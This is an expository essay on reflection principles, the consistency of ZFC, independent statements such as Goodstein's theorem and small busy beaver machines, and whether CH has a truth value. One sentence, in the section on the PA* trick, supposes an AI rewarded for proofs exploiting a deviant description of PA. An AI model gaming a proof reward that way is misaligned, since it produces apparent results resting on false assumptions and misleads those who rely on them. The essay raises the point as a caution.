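It is enough to make the slightly stronger assumption that T never proves a false claim that some number passes a computable test. T is then consistent, since an inconsistent theory would prove such false claims. If T plus Con(T) proves that some number passes a test, T alone proves that some number either encodes a contradiction in T or passes the test. This claim has the same form, so it is true. Since T is consistent, no number encodes a contradiction in T, so some number passes the test. T plus Con(T) therefore has the same property as T. Someone who trusts PA's claims of this kind can trust T₁, T₂ and every later finite stage.

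Turing proved that every true universal arithmetical statement is a theorem at stage ω + 1 of some sequence of theories. This does not get round Gödel's theorem, because stating that a theory is consistent requires a description of its axioms, and two descriptions of the same axioms can give consistency statements of very different strength.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* describes a trick that already works at the first stage. For Goldbach's conjecture, a program prints the axioms of PA one by one and tests even numbers in between. If it finds a counterexample, it prints 0 = 1 as a further axiom. Call the resulting theory PA*. It has exactly the axioms of PA if the conjecture is true, and is inconsistent if the conjecture is false. PA proves that a false conjecture would make PA* inconsistent, so it proves "if PA* is consistent, Goldbach's conjecture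 is true". Adding Con(PA*) to PA therefore gives a very short proof of the conjecture.

Turing started from the ordinary description of PA, so he could not use an unusual description until stage ω, where a program has to list infinitely many theories. His program lists T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on for as long as every number passes the test. If a number fails, the program instead lists a theory that proves the consistency of all the listed theories combined. The combined theory would then prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. PA can carry out this argument, so the next stage, which adds the consistency of the combined theory as an axiom, proves that every number passes. The proof does not use the infinitely many consistency axioms from the earlier stages.

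None of this helps anyone find out whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. To accept Con(PA*), one has to know that the program will never print 0 = 1, which amounts to knowing that the conjecture is true. The same trick would "prove" Pólya's conjecture, which is false. The corresponding theory is inconsistent, so the proof relies on a false assumption. An AI rewarded for proofs from "PA and its consistency" could exploit this unless the rules also specified how it must describe PA.

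### Feferman's extension to all of arithmetic

Turing hoped to reach more complicated truths, such as the twin prime conjecture if it is true, by adding cases of local reflection instead of consistency statements. He could not have reached all truths of that form. Let U be PA together with all true universal arithmetical statements. No computer can recognise U's axioms, but every theorem in a sequence built on local reflection follows from them. Suppose this holds for a theory T in the sequence, and consider the new axiom "if T proves A, then A":

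- If T proves A, then A follows from U, and so does the axiom.
- If T does not prove A, then "no number encodes a T-proof of A" is a true universal arithmetical statement. It belongs to U, and the axiom follows from it.

The next theory therefore proves nothing beyond U either, and U leaves out some truths of the same form as the twin prime conjecture.

In 1962 Solomon Feferman proved that uniform reflection removes this limit. Every true statement of arithmetic is a theorem of some sequence built on uniform reflection, at a stage before the ordinal ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Pakhomov and colleagues give a simpler proof and much shorter sequences. If the twin prime conjecture is true, for example, a sequence of length ω + 1 proves it.

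Their proof turns an arithmetical statement into an ordering that a computer can calculate. The statement is true exactly when the ordering contains no infinite descending sequence. Repeating uniform reflection along the ordering allows proofs by induction along it, and the original statement follows. But trusting the resulting theory requires knowing that there is no infinite descending sequence, which is equivalent to the original statement.

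Feferman also showed that a single, much longer sequence can prove all the truths of arithmetic. According to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), identifying such a sequence is harder than identifying the set of arithmetical truths.

### The implicit commitment thesis

These results leave open whether someone who accepts a theory under its ordinary description should take even the first step. Feferman wrote in 1991 that accepting a theory implicitly involves accepting the stronger systems that reflection generates. Walter Dean named this idea the implicit commitment thesis. In his formulation, anyone who accepts a theory's axioms is thereby committed to statements in the theory's language that those axioms do not prove.

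Brauer's *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (2022) argues for a version of the thesis that concerns certainty. Suppose you have no mathematical reason to doubt the axioms of T. To doubt "if T proves A, then A", you would need a plausible scenario in which T proves A but A fails. Since A follows from the axioms, one of them would also have to fail in that scenario, and you have no reason to think any of them does. So you have no reason to doubt local reflection for T. The argument requires a description of T's axioms that you recognise as a list of things you accept. This excludes PA* unless you already know that Goldbach's conjecture is true.

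Dean objected that some philosophies of mathematics justify a theory and nothing beyond it, and gave two examples. On William Tait's account of finitism, a finitist accepts every theorem of primitive recursive arithmetic but has no general concept of a function, so cannot see that the whole theory is valid. On Daniel Isaacson's view, PA contains exactly the arithmetical truths that we can perceive from our grasp of the whole numbers. Seeing that PA's Gödel sentence is true also requires the concept of a proof in PA, so Isaacson does not count the sentence as purely arithmetical.

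Brauer replies that the finitist has no description of primitive recursive arithmetic under which to accept the whole theory, so the thesis does not apply. He partly concedes the second example, granting that a clever animal might reason correctly with PA's axioms without having the concept of a proof, and that it would not be in a position to accept reflection. People have this concept, and I think an AI that can write a proof checker does too.

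Carlo Nicolai and Mario Piazza respond differently in *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories*. They hold that accepting a theory always commits someone to a fixed set of basic principles about truth, which add no new theorems about numbers. Any further commitments depend on the person's reasons for accepting the theory. In *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance*, Castaldo and Głowacki (2024) argue similarly that someone who uses a theory only as an instrument takes on weaker commitments than someone who accepts it as a foundation.

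Halbach suspects that "implicit commitment is a delusion". The usual argument for soundness is that the axioms are true and the rules of proof preserve truth, so all the theorems are true. This argument uses a concept of truth and an induction over proofs that the theory does not provide. Halbach thinks people make the argument informally and forget that they have used something beyond the theory.

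Halbach also constructs theories that seem harmless but fail under repeated reflection. One of them adds to PA a notion of truth that covers even sentences containing the word "true". It proves no new statements about numbers, and every finite stage of reflection on its logic proves only true statements about numbers, but stage ω + 1 is inconsistent. One could answer that this treatment of truth was unreasonable from the start, though Halbach then asks what makes a theory unreasonable. His examples count against a general rule that an AI should reflect on any theory it accepts for as long as it can, but they don't cast doubt on adding Con(ZFC) to ZFC.

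### Grounds for believing that ZFC is consistent

Reflection gives an AI a reason to believe Con(ZFC) only if the AI already has good reason to believe ZFC's axioms. The same reasoning committed Gottlob Frege to the consistency of axioms he accepted, in which Bertrand Russell then found a contradiction.

A proof in a stronger theory, such as ZFC plus an inaccessible cardinal, can't help someone who doubts ZFC's consistency either, because any contradiction in ZFC would also be a contradiction in the stronger theory. In a smaller example from Brauer, ZFC proves that Zermelo's set theory, which lacks the axiom of Replacement, is consistent, but the proof provides certainty only if the relevant cases of Replacement are certain. Relative consistency proofs are more useful, such as Gödel's proof that adding the axiom of choice to ZF brings no new risk of contradiction.

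Another possible ground for accepting a theory's consistency is a clear conception of what its axioms describe. In *The price of mathematical scepticism*, Levy (2021) holds that only proof or intuition can justify a mathematical belief. He argues that anyone who doubts that CH is either true or false should also doubt the consistency of third-order arithmetic, which is far weaker than ZFC and covers only numbers, sets of numbers and sets of such sets. But even a clear intuition about sets might not be enough to justify believing that ZFC is consistent. In *The consistency of ZF*, Mayberry sees a gap between the informal conception of set and the formal axioms of Replacement, and admits that our reasons for believing ZF consistent are "not entirely mathematical".

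The remaining ground for accepting a theory's consistency is experience. *Truth and Consistency* (Wiman, 2003) quotes an exchange in which Charles Parsons argued that mathematicians had used the reasoning behind ZFC for over a hundred years without meeting a contradiction. The philosopher Michael Dummett had objected to an argument of this kind, saying that to learn from experience that theories which survive for so long are usually consistent, we would need to know independently that some of them are consistent. Wiman doubts this objection, since physicists have no independent check on their laws either.

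Levy borrows a better counterexample from Hamkins. For more than three centuries, able mathematicians failed to refute the claim that Fermat's last theorem is false, until Andrew Wiles did. The comparison somewhat understates the case for ZFC's consistency, because mathematicians have used ZFC in almost every field, while hardly anyone built results on the assumption that Fermat's last theorem is false. But people tried hard to settle Fermat's problem, and few have looked seriously for a contradiction in ZFC. In an exchange reposted as *which failed attempts have there been* (2019), the set theorist Andreas Blass could think of only one competent person who had, Jack Silver.

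The proofs that people have written are also a biased sample, because they are short. Paseau (2021), in *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*, notes that mathematicians particularly distrust evidence from small cases for claims about all numbers. Con(ZFC) is a similar claim, about all proofs. Machine-checked proofs with millions of lines extend the sample, but every finite sample leaves out almost all proofs. Woodin offered to resign if anyone found a contradiction in ZFC plus infinitely many Woodin cardinals. According to O’Connor, in *ZFC + Woodin Cardinals Consistent*, he predicted that nobody would find one for 10,000 years. His prediction could be right even if the theory is inconsistent, as long as the shortest proof of a contradiction is too long to find.

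Experience supports soundness less well than consistency. Weaver (2009), in *Arithmetical soundness of ZFC*, asks how we would notice a false arithmetical theorem of ZFC if it did not contradict PA. If ZFC proved that a program halts when it actually runs for ever, running the program would never expose the mistake.

I think the record of use justifies high confidence in Con(ZFC), though not certainty, and is the only one of these grounds that could persuade someone who began with no opinion about the axioms. Quantifying that confidence is a separate problem. An AI that reports only "ZFC proves A" does not need to assume Con(ZFC). If it asserts every universal arithmetical theorem of ZFC as true, it relies on Con(ZFC) and should say so. Adding Con(ZFC) as an axiom requires a little more trust, because ZFC could be consistent and still prove the false statement that it is inconsistent.

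## Undecidable statements about whole numbers and small programs, 1977 to 2026

Gödel's sentence G concerns a theory's own proofs, and CH concerns arbitrary sets of real numbers, but independence can also arise in work that involves only whole numbers. Since 1977, logicians have found statements about colourings, trees and graphs that PA or even ZFC can't prove. They have also constructed a program with 215 states whose behaviour depends on whether ZFC is consistent.

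### Goodstein sequences

In 1944 the English logician Reuben Goodstein described sequences of whole numbers that can grow enormously but always eventually reach 0. Each sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. For example, 35 is 2^5 + 2 + 1, and since 5 is 2^2 + 1, this becomes 2^(2^2 + 1) + 2 + 1. Changing every 2 into a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term, which is 3^(3^3 + 1) + 3, or 22,876,792,454,964. The term after that comes from writing this number in powers of 3, changing every 3 into a 4 and subtracting 1, and so on.

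The sequence from 3 is short: 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence from 4 begins like this:

| Base | Term | Written in that base | With ω for the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2^2 | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

It reaches 0 after 3 × 2^402,653,211 − 3 steps, a number with more than 121 million digits.

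The last column contains Goodstein's proof that every such sequence ends. Replacing the base with ω, the first infinite ordinal, turns each term into an ordinal. Changing the base does not affect this ordinal, and subtracting 1 always lowers it. Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the sequence must end, and it can end only at 0.

In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that PA, if consistent, does not prove Goodstein's theorem. PA does prove it for each particular starting number, because a finite calculation settles each case. The ordinals for all the starting numbers approach ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. For each ordinal in this list, PA can prove that there is no infinite descent below it, but PA cannot prove the same for ε₀. Gentzen had used the absence of infinite descent below ε₀ to prove PA consistent in 1936.

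In 1983 E. A. Cichon published a short argument that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem by any method. Any PA proof that a program halts on every input yields a bound on the program's running time, and the lengths of Goodstein sequences eventually exceed every such bound.

### The Paris-Harrington theorem

If you colour every pair of numbers from 1 to 6 red or blue, there will always be three numbers whose pairs all have the same colour. Frank Ramsey proved a general version: for any k, c and m there is an N such that, however you colour the groups of k numbers from 1 to N with c colours, some set of at least m of those numbers has all its groups of k in one colour. This theorem can be proved in Peano arithmetic (PA).

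In 1977 Paris and Leo Harrington added the requirement that the single-coloured set have at least as many members as its smallest member, so {3, 8, 20} qualifies but {4, 8, 20} does not. The strengthened statement is still true. If it failed for some k, c and m, every N would have a colouring with no such set, and one could fit these together into a colouring of all the whole numbers with no such set. This is impossible because Ramsey also showed that every colouring of the whole numbers has an infinite single-coloured set, and enough of its first members make a finite set of the required kind.

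This proof uses an infinite set, and no argument within PA can replace it. Paris and Harrington showed that PA proves "if the strengthened statement holds, then PA is consistent". If PA also proved the strengthened statement, it would prove its own consistency.

In the early 1980s Harvey Friedman found a statement about finite trees that even the theories predicativists accept do not prove, though some of them are much stronger than PA. The statement is that for every n there is an m such that, in any list of m trees whose i-th tree has at most n + i nodes, some tree fits inside a later one. ZFC proves all three theorems easily, so they give mathematicians who use infinite sets no reason to look for new axioms.

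### Friedman's statements beyond ZFC

Friedman has spent decades looking for statements about finite objects that even ZFC can't prove without added large cardinal axioms. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) uses one about graphs whose points are all the sets of at most k rational numbers. Such a graph is order invariant if the relative order of the numbers in two points determines whether the points are neighbours. With k = 2, for instance, two points could be neighbours exactly when their numbers interleave, so that {1, 3} and {2, 4} are neighbours but {1, 2} and {3, 4} are not.

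The statement needs four more definitions:

- A collection of points is free if no two of its members are neighbours.
- The shift of a point adds 1 to each of its non-negative numbers. The shift of {−2, 0, 5} is {−2, 1, 6}.
- To put two points in order, compare their largest numbers, then their second largest, and so on. If one point runs out of numbers, it comes first.
- A collection X reduces a collection Y if every point of Y either belongs to X or has a neighbour in X that comes before it.

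Friedman's statement is that for all positive whole numbers k, n and r, every order invariant graph on the sets of at most k rational numbers has points x₁, …, xᵣ with two properties. First, these points and their shifts together form a free collection, and every number in them is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are at most (8knr)! in size. Second, for every positive i with (8kni)! ≤ r, the first (8kni)! of the points reduce the collection of all sets of at most k numbers taken from x₁, …, xᵢ and 0, …, n.

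The second property resembles the result of a greedy procedure, which goes through the points in order and picks each one that has no neighbour among those already picked. The shifts make the statement hard, because they must not be neighbours of the chosen points or of one another. For given k, n and r, a computer could in principle check every case, since only finitely many fractions are small enough. The statement is therefore a universal arithmetical statement, like Goldbach's conjecture.

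According to Yedidia and Aaronson, Friedman found the statement equivalent to the consistency of SRP, a theory that adds fairly mild large cardinal axioms to ZFC. If so, ZFC can't prove the statement unless ZFC is inconsistent, because the consistency of SRP implies the consistency of ZFC. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, a page maintained by people who study small programs, notes that Friedman has not published a proof.

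Logicians disagree about how much such examples matter. Friedman regards them as a step towards ordinary combinatorics in which large cardinals are indispensable. Solomon Feferman objected that Friedman had designed the statements for this purpose, and that mathematicians had not come across them in their own work. He also argued that proving them requires assuming only that large cardinal axioms are consistent, or slightly more, not that the cardinals exist. The factorials in the statement above support Feferman's first objection. But a graph theorist can understand that statement, unlike Con(SRP), without learning any logic, and a natural question that nobody has asked yet could turn out to be equivalent to it.

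### The busy beaver function

Program length is a less subjective measure of simplicity than naturalness. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó proposed a competition among Turing machines, very simple computers that read and write 0s and 1s on an endless tape. A machine has a fixed number of states. For each state and each symbol it can read, an instruction either gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, or halts the machine. The tape starts with only 0s on it.

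One two-state machine has these instructions:

- In state A, reading 0: write 1, move right, go to B.
- In state A, reading 1: write 1, move left, go to B.
- In state B, reading 0: write 1, move left, go to A.
- In state B, reading 1: halt.

It halts on its sixth step. No other two-state machine that halts runs longer, so the busy beaver number S(2) is 6. S(n), which many authors write as BB(n), is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) explains that proving a value requires exhibiting a machine that halts after exactly that many steps and showing that every other n-state machine either halts no later or never halts.

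No program can compute S(n) for every n. Such a program would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape, because an n-state machine that has not halted after S(n) steps never will. For the same reason, S(n) eventually outgrows every function that a program can compute.

A fairly small machine can encode an open problem. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 25-state machine, with a construction verified in Lean, that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Proving the value of S(25) would therefore settle the conjecture.

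### A machine that ZFC cannot settle

A machine can also list the theorems of ZFC one after another and halt if it reaches 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, this machine runs for ever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does, since that would amount to proving Con(ZFC). It also cannot prove any value, right or wrong, for S(n), where n is the machine's number of states. If ZFC proved that S(n) = b, it could also prove that the machine has not halted after b steps, and therefore that the machine never halts.

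Logicians had long known that such machines exist, but nobody had written out a small one until Yedidia and Aaronson built one with 7,910 states in 2016. Their machine tests Friedman's graph statement for every k, n and r, and halts if it finds a failure, rather than searching for contradictions directly. Translating their program directly into states would have required 340,943 states. They avoided most of these by having the machine first write a compact copy of the program on its tape and then interpret it with a fixed group of 3,860 states.

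To believe that this machine runs for ever, one has to assume the consistency of SRP and trust Friedman's unpublished result. Within weeks Stefan O'Rear had smaller machines that searched for contradictions in set theory itself, which removed both assumptions. BusyBeaverWiki lists the main reductions since then:

| Date | States | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 748 | Stefan O'Rear |
| July 2023 | 745 | Johannes Riebel |
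| August 2024 | 636 | Rohan Ridenour |
| August 2025 | 432 | Andrew Wade |
| 11 October 2026 | 335 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 | Mira, with ChatGPT |
| 19 October 2026 | 230 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT |
| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

On 5 September 2026 the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) had asked AI companies to spend heavily on this problem, partly to "give the AI bots an existential crisis". BusyBeaverWiki's newsletter *TMBR* (2026) reports that less than three weeks later Mira announced a 387-state machine found with GPT-6 Astra, and by the end of the month claimed one with 256 states. The record table leaves out these earlier announcements. The three smallest machines in the table have proofs in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, and Claude helped write all three proofs.

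These machines search for contradictions in ZF, which proves the same arithmetical statements as ZFC. PA cannot settle whether the 215-state machine halts either. If PA proved that the machine runs for ever, PA would prove ZF consistent, and therefore itself consistent.

Stronger axioms settle some of these cases but leave others undecidable. ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal proves that the 215-state machine never halts, but it can't prove the same of a machine that searches for contradictions in ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal. In February 2026 Matthew House built a 493-state machine that searches for contradictions in an even stronger theory, ZFC with arbitrarily large subtle cardinals.

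On 16 November 2026 a contributor used GPT-6 Astra to find a 192-state machine that halts exactly if Quine's New Foundations is inconsistent, as theHigherGeometer reported. The accompanying Lean proof shows that New Foundations is no stronger than a weak set theory whose consistency ZFC proves. ZFC therefore proves that the machine runs for ever, so the machine is not a new record for ZFC despite its smaller size. New Foundations, if consistent, does not prove this. PA does not prove it either, because the consistency of New Foundations implies that of PA, so the 192-state machine is a smaller example for PA than the 215-state one.

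### Five states and six

The largest busy beaver number proved so far is S(5) = 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the winning machine in 1989, and in 1990 Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove it the winner. An online collaboration, most of whose members had no academic post, finished the proof in 2024. Its final form, which the pseudonymous contributor mxdys wrote in Coq, goes through 181,385,789 machines rather than all 16.7 trillion possible instruction tables, because many tables differ only in state names or in instructions that the machine never reaches.

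Simulation was enough for the machines that halt. The proof usually shows that a machine never halts by finding a set of configurations that includes the starting one, contains no halting one, and has no step leading out of it. All the general methods failed on thirteen machines. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. The proof for another, Skelet #17, took a whole paper, Xu's *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (2024), and almost 7,000 lines of Coq.

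Coq's logic is stronger than ZF, but according to BusyBeaverWiki, ZF can formalise everything used in the Coq proof of S(5). ZFC therefore determines S(5). Since it does not determine S(215), the first value it fails to determine lies in the range from S(6) to S(215). Aaronson has conjectured that ZFC does not determine S(20) and that PA does not determine S(10).

BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives a lower bound for S(6), from June 2025, of 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8. Here 10↑↑8 means a tower of eight 10s, each the exponent of the one below. The bound is a tower of 10s whose height is itself a tower of 10↑↑8 tens.

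The main obstacle to finding S(6) is machines that seem to run for ever, though no one can prove that they do. One of these, a six-state machine called Antihydra, in effect starts from 8 and repeatedly replaces an even number x with 3x/2 and an odd one with (3x − 1)/2, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202 and so on. It halts if the sequence so far ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

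Antihydra halts if a running balance, which rises by 2 at each even number and falls by 1 at each odd one, drops below 0. If odd and even numbers turned up at random like fair coin tosses, the chance p that the balance ever falls 1 below its present value would satisfy p = 1/2 + p³/2, because the balance either falls at once or rises by 2 and must later fall by 3. The solution below 1 is (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. The balance has already grown so large that it would have to fall by 1,073,720,885 for Antihydra to halt, and Blanchard and colleagues put the chance of halting at about 4.84 × 10^−224,394,395.

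The numbers are not really coin tosses, and Blanchard and colleagues warn that bad models of this kind have predicted with certainty that some machines would halt when they provably never do. Antihydra is a hard problem, but nobody has shown that it is independent of any standard theory. Researchers have been steadily solving other machines. The number of unsolved six-state machines, counting equivalent ones once, fell from 964 on 8 September 2026 to 797 on 30 September, partly thanks to AI. Blanchard and colleagues had followed Brady's example and predicted that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6).

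### Does the 215-state machine halt?

Each step of the 215-state machine follows from the one before, so after any given number of steps it has either halted or not. If the standard natural numbers are determinate, which some philosophers dispute, there is a fact about whether the machine ever halts, even though ZFC does not settle the question.

If ZFC is consistent, there are models of ZFC in which the 215-state machine halts, but only after a nonstandard number of steps. *Curious properties of free hypergraph C\*-algebras* (2018) discusses the possibility that ZFC might prove that some machine halts when it halts only after a nonstandard number of steps. A consistent theory can prove its own inconsistency, so calling the 215-state machine's halting independent of ZFC requires the further assumption that ZFC does not prove its own inconsistency.

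If the machine halted, ZFC would be inconsistent, but running it is a poor way to look for a contradiction. Its designers minimised the number of states without regard for speed, so any feasible run would cover only very simple proofs. The proofs mathematicians have already written are better evidence about whether ZFC is consistent, and a deliberate search for a contradiction by people or AI systems would be better still. In principle, we could conclude that the machine never halts if it were still running after S(215) steps, but that number is far too large to use, and any sound theory that proves its value also proves Con(ZFC).

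There is also no estimate like the one for Antihydra, because contradictions do not appear at random in a list of theorems. Russell's contradiction in Frege's axioms has a very short proof, but someone sampling other theorems of Frege's system could easily have missed it.

Failed attempts to refute theories stronger than ZFC also give a little evidence that ZFC is consistent. Every contradiction in ZFC is a contradiction in ZFC with subtle cardinals, so if the 215-state machine halts, House's 493-state machine halts too. The 493-state machine could halt while the 215-state machine runs for ever, because a contradiction in the larger theory might depend on the assumption of subtle cardinals.

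## Whether undecidable statements have truth values, 1998 to 2026

If ZFC is consistent, it proves neither Con(ZFC) nor CH. An AI asked about either statement could answer that it is true, that it is false, that nobody knows, or that there is no fact to know. The choice depends partly on whether statements that the axioms leave open have truth values, meaning that they are true or false whether or not anyone can find out which. Most philosophers and logicians treat Con(ZFC) and CH differently here but disagree about why.

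### A single universe of sets

On the universe view, there is one universe of all sets, and every statement about sets is true or false in it. The independence of CH then shows only that ZFC is too weak to decide it. Hamkins (2011) rejects this view in *The set-theoretic multiverse* but describes it as commonly held.

Levy argues that the independence of CH is no reason to deny that it has a truth value, even if we can never settle it. Nobody will ever know whether Cleopatra ate an even number of grapes, but we don't conclude that there was no fact about it. This argument doesn't address whether the phrase "all sets of real numbers" picks out one definite collection. For that, Levy relies on the intuition that a function from one set to another consists of independent arbitrary choices, one for each member of the first set. He finds the intuition strong enough to accept, though with some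 ambivalence.

Donald Martin argued that there cannot be two rival universes of sets. Suppose there are two, and that each stage of both contains all subsets of the stage before. The first stage is empty in both. If the universes agree up to some stage, any subset of that stage in one universe is also in the other, because both contain all subsets. They therefore agree at the next stage too. CH is about sets that appear soon after stage ω, so it has the same truth value in both.

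Hamkins objects that this comparison works only if the two universes share a notion of ordinal, because otherwise their stages may not match. The comparison also assumes that "all subsets" has one fixed meaning, which the sceptic doubts. A model of ZFC that lacks some real numbers still satisfies the axiom that every set has a set of all its subsets, because the axiom refers only to sets in the model.

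### Hamkins's multiverse

Hamkins thinks that there are many universes of sets, each as real as the single universe is supposed to be. He compares forcing to the introduction of complex numbers. No real number is a square root of −1, but mathematicians found one in a larger number system. In the same way, a universe V has forcing extensions with sets that V lacks. Forcing can extend any universe to one where the continuum hypothesis (CH) is true or to one where it is false, so Hamkins compares CH to a light switch. He regards the question of CH as settled by the detailed knowledge that set theorists now have of where it holds and where it fails.

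Set theorists once hoped to find an obviously true principle and prove that it decides CH. Hamkins's main argument is that this can no longer succeed. He predicts that set theorists will stop finding a principle obvious as soon as they learn that it excludes CH, because they have worked in too many universes where CH holds. For example, many mathematicians find it obvious that a larger set always has more subsets, but set theorists almost never accept this as an axiom. They know that it fails in Cohen's original model without CH, where the set of whole numbers has as many subsets as the larger set of countable ordinals.

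Even if Hamkins is right about how set theorists will react, it does not follow that the universes they describe exist. Someone who believes in a single universe can treat a forcing extension as a simulation inside V. Hamkins accepts that such simulations come close to real extensions, but he wants an explanation of how so much experience with other universes could be an illusion. He also suggests that if the founders of set theory had adopted the axiom about larger sets, its failures might now look as strange as failures of the axiom of choice do to some mathematicians. If so, what set theorists find obvious depends partly on their training, which makes it weaker evidence for either view. Kant (2025), in *The Multiverse View and Set-Theoretic Practice*, found from interviews that Hamkins's account fits the work of some set theorists but not others.

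Hamkins extends his doubts to the whole numbers. In the Mindscape podcast episode *Joel David Hamkins on Puzzles of Reality and Infinity*, he called the "and so on" in "0, 1, 2, 3, and so on" hopelessly vague. There is a proof that only one structure satisfies the axioms of arithmetic when induction applies to every set of numbers. Hamkins replies that this proof takes place within set theory, so any unclarity about "every set" carries over to "number". He also proposes that every universe of sets looks defective from some better universe, even in its whole numbers. Forcing never changes the truth value of an arithmetical statement, but he expects that someone will eventually find a way to alter arithmetic as flexibly as forcing alters set theory.

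If all models of ZFC count equally, Con(ZFC) has no truth value either, because it is true in some models and false in others, provided that ZFC does not prove its own inconsistency. Barton and Waxman argue in *Is the radical multiverse view coherent?* that this version of the view undermines itself. They attribute to Hamkins the principle that a statement is determinate only if it has the same truth value in all models of ZFC. But ZFC has infinitely many axioms, one for each formula of certain kinds, and a model with nonstandard numbers also has formulas of nonstandard length. What the axioms of ZFC are, and which structures are models of it, therefore varies from model to model.

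Barton and Waxman offer two ways out. One is to accept that the whole numbers are determinate, which means giving up the principle. The other is to consider only "feasible" fragments of ZFC, which departs from how set theorists work. Hamkins may have a third option, since he writes that nobody has to treat all universes as equal, but he would then have to explain why universes in which ZFC is consistent are better.

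### Feferman's claim that CH is indefinite

Solomon Feferman doubted that CH has a truth value, though he did not believe in many universes. He thought CH depends on the concept of an arbitrary set, which he considered vague and impossible to make precise without changing what it is about. Feferman (1997), in *Is CH a definite mathematical problem?*, called this a "gut feeling" based on history and philosophy. The history includes the failed attempts to settle CH and Lévy and Solovay's proof that assuming a measurable cardinal does not settle it. Silver (2008), in *CH and mathematics*, quotes Feferman's later description of CH as independent of "all remotely plausible axioms extending ZFC". Supporters of Martin's maximum, which refutes CH, would not accept that description.

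In 2011 Feferman turned his claim into a mathematical conjecture. He proposed that a statement A is definite if "A or not A" holds, and that we should use classical logic for definite matters and constructive logic for the rest. His theory applies classical logic to statements that refer only to members of given sets, and constructive logic to statements about all sets. It assumes that the real numbers form a set, but not that the sets of real numbers do. Feferman conjectured that this theory does not prove "CH or not CH". Rathjen proved the conjecture in *Indefiniteness in semi-intuitionistic set theories* (2014).

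Rathjen's proof starts by supposing that the theory proves "CH or not CH". One could then extract, from the theory's proof of that statement, a generalised computer program that works on infinite sets. Given the real numbers of a universe, the program would output "CH" or "not CH", with evidence for that output. It would have to work in every universe in a certain family, each constructed similarly to Gödel's L.

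1. Rathjen constructs a universe in this family in which CH is false. The program answers "not CH", and its computation uses only a bounded part of the universe.
2. He then uses forcing to construct another universe in the family, with the same real numbers, in which CH is true. The extra information that makes CH true lies outside the part that the computation used.
3. The program receives the same input in the new universe, carries out the same computation and again answers "not CH".
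4. In the new universe one can compute evidence for CH, so the answer is wrong. The program therefore cannot exist, and the theory does not prove "CH or not CH".

Feferman's theory does prove "Con(ZFC) or not Con(ZFC)", because Con(ZFC) refers only to whole numbers, which form a set. By his test, every statement of arithmetic is definite, and so is every statement about all real numbers. If one adds the axiom that the sets of real numbers form a set, "CH or not CH" follows immediately. Rathjen's theorem therefore shows that Feferman's line between definite and indefinite statements can be drawn precisely. But the theorem gives no reason to draw the line there if one has no doubts about the collection of all sets of real numbers. Rathjen leaves the philosophical conclusion to the reader.

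In reply to Feferman, martdowd (2014), in *Thoughts on CH 1*, pointed out that ZFC proves that CH is either true or false, and concluded that CH is a definite problem within ZFC. But "CH or not CH" also holds in a multiverse, since each universe satisfies either CH or its negation. Similarly, the axioms of geometry without the parallel axiom prove that either the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees or they do not, and nobody infers from this that only one geometry exists. Friedman (2014), in *Thoughts on CH 1*, did not object to the general direction of Feferman's views, but was uneasy about calling a problem definite or indefinite without reference to what mathematicians do.

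### Clarke-Doane's pluralism

The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane defends a form of pluralism modelled on geometry. The parallel axiom is true of Euclidean lines and false of hyperbolic ones, so pure mathematicians do not ask whether it is true of lines in general. Clarke-Doane holds that CH is similarly true of some kinds of sets and false of others.

His argument concerns how anyone could know about sets. Sets have no effects on us, so if there were only one universe of sets, it would be hard to explain why set theorists' beliefs about it should be reliable. They could have settled on different axioms, and would then have been wrong with no way to notice. The difficulty is smaller if there are structures to match every consistent choice of axioms, because set theorists who had chosen differently would have had true beliefs about different sets. The practical question of which concept of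 set to use remains, and further facts about sets do not answer it.

This explains set theorists' reliability only if they can tell which theories are consistent. Consistency is a claim about infinitely many possible proofs, which affect us no more than sets do. The problem of knowledge therefore also arises for Con(ZFC), though many people find it less troubling in that form.

### Field and the meaning of "finite"

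In 1998 the philosopher Hartry Field asked which undecidable sentences have determinate truth values. He thought that nothing in the way we use the word "set" settles the continuum hypothesis, but he did not want to say the same about arithmetic. However, Peano arithmetic also has models with nonstandard numbers, which count as finite in those models although they have infinitely many predecessors. Field needed something to fix the meaning of "finite" so that it excludes these numbers.

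He proposed that physical facts about time could do this. If time goes on for ever and no two moments are infinitely many seconds apart, then a collection is finite exactly when one could match its members with events that lie between two moments and are at least a second apart. An infinite collection would not fit between any two moments, and every finite collection would fit because time never ends. An ideal copy of the 215-state machine that searches for contradictions in set theory, making one step per second, would then either halt at some moment or run for ever.

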